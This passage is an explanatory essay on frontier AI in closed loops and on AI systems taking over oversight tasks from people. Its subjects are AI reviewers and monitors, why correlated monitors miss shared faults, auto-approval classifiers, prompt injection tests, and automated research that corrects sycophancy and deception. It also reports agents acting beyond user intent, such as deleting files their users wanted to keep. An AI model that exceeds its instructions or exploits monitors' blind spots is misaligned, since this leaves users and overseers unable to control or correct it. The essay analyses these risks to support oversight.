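# Frontier AI in closed loops and the risk that it comes to govern itself

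## What is a closed loop, and what would it mean for AI to govern itself?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the tools and software they run with. Many now work as agents, which carry out a task by taking a step, looking at the result and picking the next step, sometimes for hours without a person approving anything in between. The companies that build these systems also use them to write, test and review the code behind the next ones. The worry is that people will hand over, piece by piece, the work of setting rules for AI, checking it and correcting it, until AI systems in practice do that work for one another. This worry combines the idea of a feedback loop, which engineers have long understood, with the idea of governing, which is defined more loosely.

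### Open and closed loops

An open-loop controller acts without measuring the thing it controls. For example, a boiler on a timer burns for an hour every morning whether the house is cold or not. A closed-loop controller measures the result and uses the measurement to set its next action. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, explains this with the standard example of a household thermostat. A sensor reads the room temperature. The controller subtracts that reading from the setpoint, the temperature somebody asked for, to get what engineers call the error. If the room is too cold, the gas valve opens and the furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than the setpoint. Then the valve shuts, the house cools a little, and the cycle starts again.

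The chapter also uses a car's cruise control to show numerically how much the measurement helps. Suppose each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade subtracts 5 mph, so that the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w the grade. An open-loop controller aiming for a speed r sets u = r/10 and keeps it fixed. With a target of 65 mph, the car goes exactly 65 on a level road but drops to 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle according to the error, u = 10(r − y). Substituting gives y = (100r − 5w)/101, so the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. (The car also runs about 0.6 mph slow on a level road, which engineers correct by raising the setpoint slightly.) Most of the appeal of closed loops, here and elsewhere, is that the controller needs no information about hills or other disturbances, because it corrects for whatever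 pushes the speed away from the target, including things its designer never thought of.

A person can be part of a closed loop. A driver who watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal is closing the loop, which engineers call manual control. In discussions of AI, "closing the loop" usually means removing the person. From here on, "closed loop" has that narrower sense, in which an evaluation of a system's results changes what the system does next with no person in between.

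### Why an evaluation has to come back

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Worley (2024) applied the engineers' terms to AI, defining a closed-loop system as one whose outputs return to it as inputs. His example is a machine that makes paperclips. When output falls short, someone else has to improve an open-loop version, whereas a closed-loop version can improve itself if its design lets it respond usefully to the feedback.

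In a comment under the post, Jordan Reynolds objected that this definition is too broad. A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so its outputs return as inputs even if nothing measures whether the text is any good. Reynolds calls such a system autoregressive. On his account, a closed loop has inputs, a function that turns them into outputs, and an evaluation of those outputs against some objective, which must feed back into the input.

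The correction fits the thermostat, although engineers usually send back the raw measurement and let the controller compare it with the setpoint, while Reynolds sends back the result of the comparison. Either way, the thermostat needs a setpoint, because temperature readings alone don't determine when to open the valve. A model that rereads its own draft, finds a mistake and rewrites the passage is a borderline case. It has evaluated its own work, so by Reynolds's definition it has closed a loop. Another comment under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that some systems are more closed than others, because they get more information back and make more use of it.

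What the evaluation measures also matters. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the heating stays off and the author's study gets cold. The loop is working, but it only keeps one spot on the wall at the right temperature.

### Three loops of different sizes

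The smallest loop that matters here runs inside a single task and ends when the task does. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes one such test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The timing and the checks are the evaluation, and people fixed both in advance. Only the code and the record of earlier attempts change from one attempt to the next.

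The development loop is the cycle in which a company designs, trains, tests and improves its AI systems. Evaluation in this loop changes the next model, so its effects outlast any one task. People still do parts of this work. Anthropic says that, for now, people are better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of automated research in general, similarly reports that people still curate the data, choose the training settings and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation. If AI systems took over all of this work, designing and building more capable successors that then did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

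A third kind of loop runs through an institution and may have no designer. Worley concedes in his post that two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one. An insurer might buy one AI system to assess claims, another to flag unusual payouts, and a third to revise the claims guidelines every month in light of the flags. Each is open-loop on its own and looks unremarkable to the department that bought it. Together they form a closed loop, in which an evaluation of last month's payouts changes next month's decisions. The third system closes the loop because it carries a judgement about the results back to the start. By Reynolds's test, passing outputs along a chain would not be enough.

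A person can be missing from one of these loops and present in another, so saying that an AI system "runs in a closed loop" leaves out the key detail of which loops have no person in them.

### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training material. Someone who uses an AI agent today may have all three roles.

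*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most exact definitions of a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process reaches a decision by itself every time, but the person can prevent, modify or override it. Both definitions hold "with respect to a decision process", and this qualification matters a good deal in practice.

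A person's role can change while the coding task stays the same. In this example, a web shop's checkout page rejects some valid postcodes, and an engineer wants it fixed.

At first the engineer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code, reads them, pastes them in and tests the page herself. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls this "AI in the loop", a good name because the person makes the decisions and the software assists.

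Next she gives the job to an agent that asks permission before every edit and command. She is in the loop at each step. The questions soon become tedious, so she lets the agent edit and test without asking, and keeps only the final approval before the change goes live. The agent's loop of editing and testing is now closed, but she is still in the loop for the decision to release.

Then the company changes the default so that fixes go live automatically once they pass their tests. The engineer is now "on the loop", meaning that she sees each fix in a list and can undo it. In the last version, a second AI system reviews the fix, a third releases it, and a monitoring system opens the next task when it detects a rise in checkout errors. The engineer is now "out of the loop", because no step waits for her and nobody is watching the list.

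The middle versions differ in what happens when the engineer goes on holiday. If her approval is a required step, fixes pile up until she returns or someone replaces her, but if she is on the loop, they keep going live and nothing seems different from outside. This is a reason to treat the difference as one of kind, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does, following Baum and Laux. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) instead puts human involvement on a scale from 1 (people keep full control) to 0 (the AI operates alone). The scale is useful for setting policy in a security team, but it hides the point at which work can continue without a person.

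Baum and Laux's formal definition also has a weakness, because it counts a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop however routine it has become. An engineer who approves forty changes in a morning without opening them is still constitutive in their sense, since nothing ships without her approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes the auditor's view that if approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It proposes that auditors check how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and that they test reviewers by planting harmless-looking proposals that contain serious errors. The auditor's view seems better for the question of who governs, because the causal definition only establishes whether a person's approval is necessary, and a person can give a necessary approval without deciding anything.

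In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone said that having a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of a time when "we can incrementally release the human." A defence project was the exception, because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

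### What governing consists of

People who are out of the loop no longer run the process, but they can still have a say in how it is governed. In the security teams that *A Unified Framework* describes, the most senior analysts are out of the loop for individual incidents, but their work includes overseeing the AI and looking after ethics and policy.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources. This also involves creating mechanisms to enforce the rules, processes to resolve disputes about how they apply, and accountability when someone breaks them. Ball is writing about how people should govern AI companies, so the definition needs some adapting before it can be used to ask whether AI could govern.

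The first task, setting rules, stays the same. Enforcement begins with finding out whether anyone has broken a rule, so the second task is checking compliance. In an automated process, disputes about how a rule applies become decisions about exceptions, so the third task is deciding whether a rule covers a case and whether a system may depart from it. Accountability is harder to carry over because Ball has fines and liability in mind, and an AI system has no money to lose and no licence to protect. People and companies can still answer for what a system does, but someone must correct or stop the system itself. This is the fourth task, and it includes the rest of enforcement.

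In the web shop, a person or an AI system could do any of the four tasks. The first might be deciding that no change to the payment code goes live without a second review, and the second might be checking that the reviews took place. The third might be deciding whether an urgent fix may skip the review when the checkout is down on a Sunday night. If an agent skips the review without permission, the fourth might be reversing its change and withdrawing its access.

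As a working definition, AI systems are self-governing when AI in effect carries out the tasks of governing them, whatever the formal rules say. "In effect" covers cases like the engineer with her forty approvals. If a person always signs off on an AI reviewer's verdict, then AI is checking compliance, even if the company handbook gives that duty to a named employee. The definition applies to each task separately, because a company might leave nearly all checking to AI but have people make every decision about rules. It would make little sense to call that company's systems simply self-governing or not.

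Nothing in this requires a machine to be conscious or to want power. A thermostat holds a room at 65°F without wanting anything. It doesn't govern itself, because the householder chooses the setpoint. But some newer thermostats, as the textbook chapter notes, learn from a household's habits what the temperature should be. Such a thermostat has taken over a small part of the rule-setting without any intent to do so, though the householder can still turn the dial back.

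Ball describes governing as a relationship that often works through incentives and seldom amounts to absolute control. AI systems could therefore govern other AI systems while people kept a good deal of influence, just as people now govern AI without controlling everything it does. A closed development loop is also different from self-government. AI systems might one day design their successors under rules that people write, check and enforce, or people might design every model but leave the supervision of those models to AI.

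### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the problem as one of speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His evidence was modest, a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He argued that a machine that works faster than its overseers, even if it is no cleverer, may finish a task long before they understand what it did, so their criticism arrives too late to matter.

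Wiener also included the overseer in his analysis. "Human action is a feedback action," he wrote, so an overseer with an off switch needs information to tell when to press it. Wiener compared an overseer without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they receive no feedback about the position of their body.

Five years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity will also surpass them at this one, and an "intelligence explosion" must follow. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the argument in full. Good called the first ultraintelligent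 machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which means people would learn how to govern the machine from the machine itself.

Worley stated the concern without referring to any particular kind of machine. He argued that an open-loop AI needs a person to improve it, and that with each improvement the person can apply judgement about what people care about. Closing the loop removes that chance, so he favoured legal limits on closed-loop AI. He didn't consider the argument especially original and said he had been making it in conversation for ten years.

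By 2026 the companies themselves were using the phrase. On 4 June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported on Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. The essay's timeline of how Anthropic's work has changed ends with a stage headed "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?". At that stage, agents could build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. Anthropic writes that the industry is not there yet and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. In the preceding stage, labelled "Today", agents already run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

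## How much of AI development do AI systems already run?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their own research and development AI systems now do. The share depends heavily on the stage of development. AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people still choose the problems and decide what to release. The table gives a rough division of labour for the second half of 2026, based mainly on the two companies' own accounts.

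| Stage | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Very little | Set research priorities |
| Designing experiments | Propose and design experiments on a problem someone has set | Choose the problem and usually the measure of success |
| Writing code | Write most of it | Give directions and review |
| Running experiments | Launch runs, watch them and fix crashes | Step in on many of the longer tasks |
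| Judging results | Score results against a fixed measure and criticise drafts | Decide which results to trust and which ideas to pursue |
| Deciding on release | Check code before it goes into use | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model |

### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared codebase it runs. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its method for tracing authorship misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes files that other software generated, so people typed only part of it. The company's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

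The share of lines of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its share of the work. One guess, from an October 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

Anthropic's other figures are higher than that. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

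Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so they increase the amount of code much more than the pace of research.

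An agent's success rate is a better measure than how much it writes. Anthropic uses Claude to judge its staff's Claude Code sessions, and a session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work Anthropic would normally have expected.

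The 76% should be interpreted cautiously, because a Claude judge may overlook the same mistakes that a Claude agent makes. Staff also choose which jobs to give the agent, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can move the rate in the short term. Fixing the crash was open-ended only in that nobody knew the cause, since it would be clear to everyone when the jobs stopped crashing.

### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

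AI systems do best at experiments when the scoring method is fixed in advance. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The result is useful for comparing one model with another, or with a person, on the same code.

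A larger project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gave Claude-powered agents a research problem, namely whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem has a natural scale. The floor is the score that the weak supervisor gets by itself, and the ceiling is the score that the strong model gets after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

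share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. For illustration, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. They ran for 800 hours in total, and the computing cost about $18,000.

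That result is impressive, but the agents had far more time. Two people working forty-hour weeks put in 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The most serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the size that companies sell. A method can come close to the ceiling in a small experiment partly because it suits that experiment, and the score doesn't measure how much of the gain will carry over.

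Anthropic describes this as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same project as automatically verifiable, since a program could score each attempt by the strong model's performance. The second classification is more useful for judging how far the development loop has closed, because the agents could choose their methods but never had to decide what would count as an answer.

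The same distinction applies to much of the other evidence. In CORE-Bench, an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a necessary research skill, but the published paper already contains the correct result.

### Knowing what to try next

Anthropic tested whether Claude could make the decisions that steer an investigation. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code on problems such as a model's unexplained low score, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether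 the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge favored Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

In those 129 moments, the researcher's choice was known to have room for improvement, so 64% is not a general comparison between the model and people. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice. The models had the better suggestion in only about 20% of them, which is some reassurance that a Claude judge doesn't automatically prefer Claude's ideas.

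Together, the two results suggest that the model would be much more useful as a second opinion for a researcher who suspects a dead end than as a replacement for the researcher. Suppose that researchers choose the wrong next step a fraction p of the time. If the model has the better idea in 64% of those cases and 20% of the others, it has the better idea in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of all cases. This reaches one half only when p is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong about two times in three before the model's suggestion was better more often than not. The calculation is crude, because it ignores choices that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models as a group.

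The judge could also see where the researcher's choice had led, but not where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. This probably favored the models in the first test, where the judge saw the researcher's detour, and counted against them in the second, where it saw the researcher succeed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgement from outside the companies, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers, but not the paper itself. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has shifted. Each paper's original authors,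 who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for experiments on specialised chips, and full access to the web.

The agents managed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found the fault and fixed it. The team had to fix one bug in OpenClaw itself, gave the agents an extra 24 hours (included in the six days), and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents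 to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research, however, was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' first ideas, but gave them up after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

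Each agent could send its draft to a second AI system that acted as a referee, and these internal reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the experiments. On judging results, the study shows that AI reviewers could find faults in a bad paper, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. The team found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent data, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

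Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software, produced a similar paper with nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't specific to one model or one piece of software. It is limited to models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with newer ones.

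AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three manuscripts for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues don't put much weight on such cases. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half the papers accepted in the first. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the one that gets accepted.

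It is less clear how much a lack of research judgement holds AI development back. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work. If Anthropic is right, an agent that can't write a good NeurIPS paper could still do most of what moves a company's models forward. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that someone has already defined. Anthropic's 76% and the two rejected papers are therefore compatible. The agents were bad at judging when a research question had an adequate answer, but fixing a crash doesn't require that judgement because an engineer can see whether the crash has stopped.

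### Measuring the whole loop

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which tries to express in a single number how much of the company's AI development AI systems run. It also reported measurements of how the company oversees its agents and divides up its computing power. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no person in the loop. The levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

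Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close human direction) or above, so AL3 was still the most common level, at no less than 64% of the work. No measured area had reached AL5, at which a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

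Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings, and according to Mint the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. A model reading those records has to infer how closely someone directed a piece of work, because colleagues may never have written that down. The 26% figure therefore depends on how the model distinguishes close direction from supervision. If it applied the same standard in both months, the rise from under 1% is more trustworthy than the 26% itself.

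The levels also don't map neatly onto the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on it, because "leads" describes who does the work without specifying who makes the final decision. A supervisor at AL4 might have to approve the finished work before anyone uses it, or might only be able to step in if something looks wrong.

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. Running time doesn't measure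 useful output, and several agents may be working on one person's project at once.

The intern often needs human help. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these assessments too, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 76%. Anthropic doesn't count a session as successful if the agent needed correcting, while OpenAI counts tasks that succeeded with help, so many of OpenAI's successes might be failures under Anthropic's rule.

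OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and experiment monitoring, so much that one team had stopped holding the office hours where researchers brought their problems. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. That share probably understates planning somewhat, because OpenAI measured the volume of text and a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. But the small share is consistent with OpenAI's account that people still set priorities, choose which results to follow up, and decide on scaling and release.

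Nearly all of these figures come from companies describing themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found the existing evidence insufficient for measuring automated AI research and almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but the company's 81-page document on its models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this.

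In the autumn, Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, examine internal data and interview about fifteen staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Their account fits the index, in which most work was still at AL3. METR also estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

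Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. METR and Anthropic also differed on how to classify what they saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

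## Which governing tasks are passing from people to AI?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI now does part of all four governing tasks: checking compliance, deciding exceptions, correcting systems and setting rules. It decides many of the exceptions that coding agents request, but in rule-making it mainly comments and drafts.

### Checking

Before a proposed change can enter Anthropic's codebase, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them.

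This is a real gain, because the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs. But Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the test mainly shows how well AI checks people's work. Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer mostly checks Claude's work, and the one-third figure may not apply to that work. Anthropic also gives no rate of false alarms, so it's hard to tell how much of the engineers' time the reviewer wastes.

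AI also grades and monitors other AI. Claude judges whether Anthropic's coding sessions succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study of automated safety research in which AI monitored the AI researchers. Before an experiment could run, one monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and another compared it with the agent's written description. After each run, AI scanned the full record of the agent's actions and reasoning.

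People at Anthropic still review code and decide which research results to trust, but there is now so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. In a full handover, an AI reviewer's approval would be enough to deploy a change. AI would also decide what counts as a defect, and other AI systems would test whether the reviewer still worked.

### Why a similar reviewer is a weak check

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its code and 20 of them are faulty. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of faults finds 16 and misses 4. Now suppose the reviewer resembles the system that wrote the code and has the same blind spots, so it can't detect half the faults. It still catches 80% of the 10 faults it can detect, which is 8, but 12 get through, three times as many as with the independent reviewer.

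Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. If h is the share of faults that none of them can see, and each of k reviewers catches 80% of the rest, the number of faults left is

20 × (h + (1 − h) × 0.2^k)

With h at one half, a second similar reviewer reduces the 12 remaining faults to 10.4, and adding more similar reviewers can't bring the number below 10. Two fully independent reviewers would leave 0.8 on average. The company might not notice the problem, because if it tested its reviewer on faults invented by a similar model, it could easily measure a catch rate of 80% when the true rate was 40%.

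The figure of one half is only an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research agents' errors are likely to be more correlated than people's, because the agents may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes. For example, agents that learned from the same flawed reward signal inherit the same biases. The paper doesn't measure how large the overlap is.

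People have shared blind spots too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists believed for decades in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. So a person isn't necessarily a better reviewer than an AI system. Using both makes sense because they probably miss different things. Anthropic's retrospective test supports this, since Claude found faults that skilled engineers had missed. A company that replaces its last human reviewers with a third copy of the model may therefore lose more protection than it expects, even if the model is the better reviewer on average.

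The problem also affects whole bodies of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one paper would, even if each is otherwise sound. Somebody who counts them separately will then be far too confident.

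In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents proposing methods and the monitor approving their code were both Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor had a narrower job and different instructions, which should help it notice things that the proposing agents ignored, but would not help with a mistake that the model can't recognise in any role.

### Deciding exceptions

Coding agents often work in a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer where they can do little damage. Sooner or later an agent needs something outside it, such as a website or another folder, and somebody has to decide whether to allow this. The simplest way is to ask the user each time, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

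Auto mode gives these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that examines each action before the agent takes it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default setting in Claude Code by 7 August 2026. The change applied first to individual subscribers and small teams. Auto mode remained optional for large organisations and for developers who reach Claude through cloud providers, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too within about a month, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

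OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. To act outside its sandbox, Codex sends a request to a second agent, which approves or refuses it after considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI keeps the two roles separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, while the reviewing agent has no task to finish. OpenAI uses the feature in its own work, and its paper *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer may approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation.

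OpenAI reports that with this feature on, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. The 99% is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal. If a careful person would have refused 5 out of 1,000 requests, the roughly 10 that the reviewer blocks might include all 5 or none of them. OpenAI also says that the reviewer performed well on its tests of dangerous actions, which is better evidence than the approval rate.

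Backslash Security, a security company, reports that in Anthropic's own measurements, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user intended. The company considers this almost certainly better than relying on users, who approve 93% of requests. But most requests may well be harmless, in which case approving 93% of them would be reasonable. A fair comparison would need the share of overeager actions that users miss.

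The results look better for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but has doubts. Even if it has, an agent could still exceed its instructions without any attacker, for example by deleting files its user wanted to keep. The 17% concerned failures of this kind, which the prompt injection test did not cover.

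People still set the sandbox's boundary and the security policy, and decide whether to use automatic review at all. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, explains that it changes only the reviewer and leaves the agent's limits the same. An early version of Claude Code's auto mode also returned to manual approval if blocked actions accumulated, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. A full handover would remove these remaining roles. AI would adjust the policy and the boundary based on its own record of approvals, without returning to a person when something looked wrong.

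### Correcting

Developers usually correct a model's unwanted behavior by training it further. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work on small, openly available models. They chose ten kinds of misalignment to correct, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hiding uncertainty and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

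For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Then five more agents, called automated alignment researchers in the paper, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, got its code approved and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the score to a shared forum where the others could copy or improve the method. The rules forbade using test data or training the model on answers from a stronger model.

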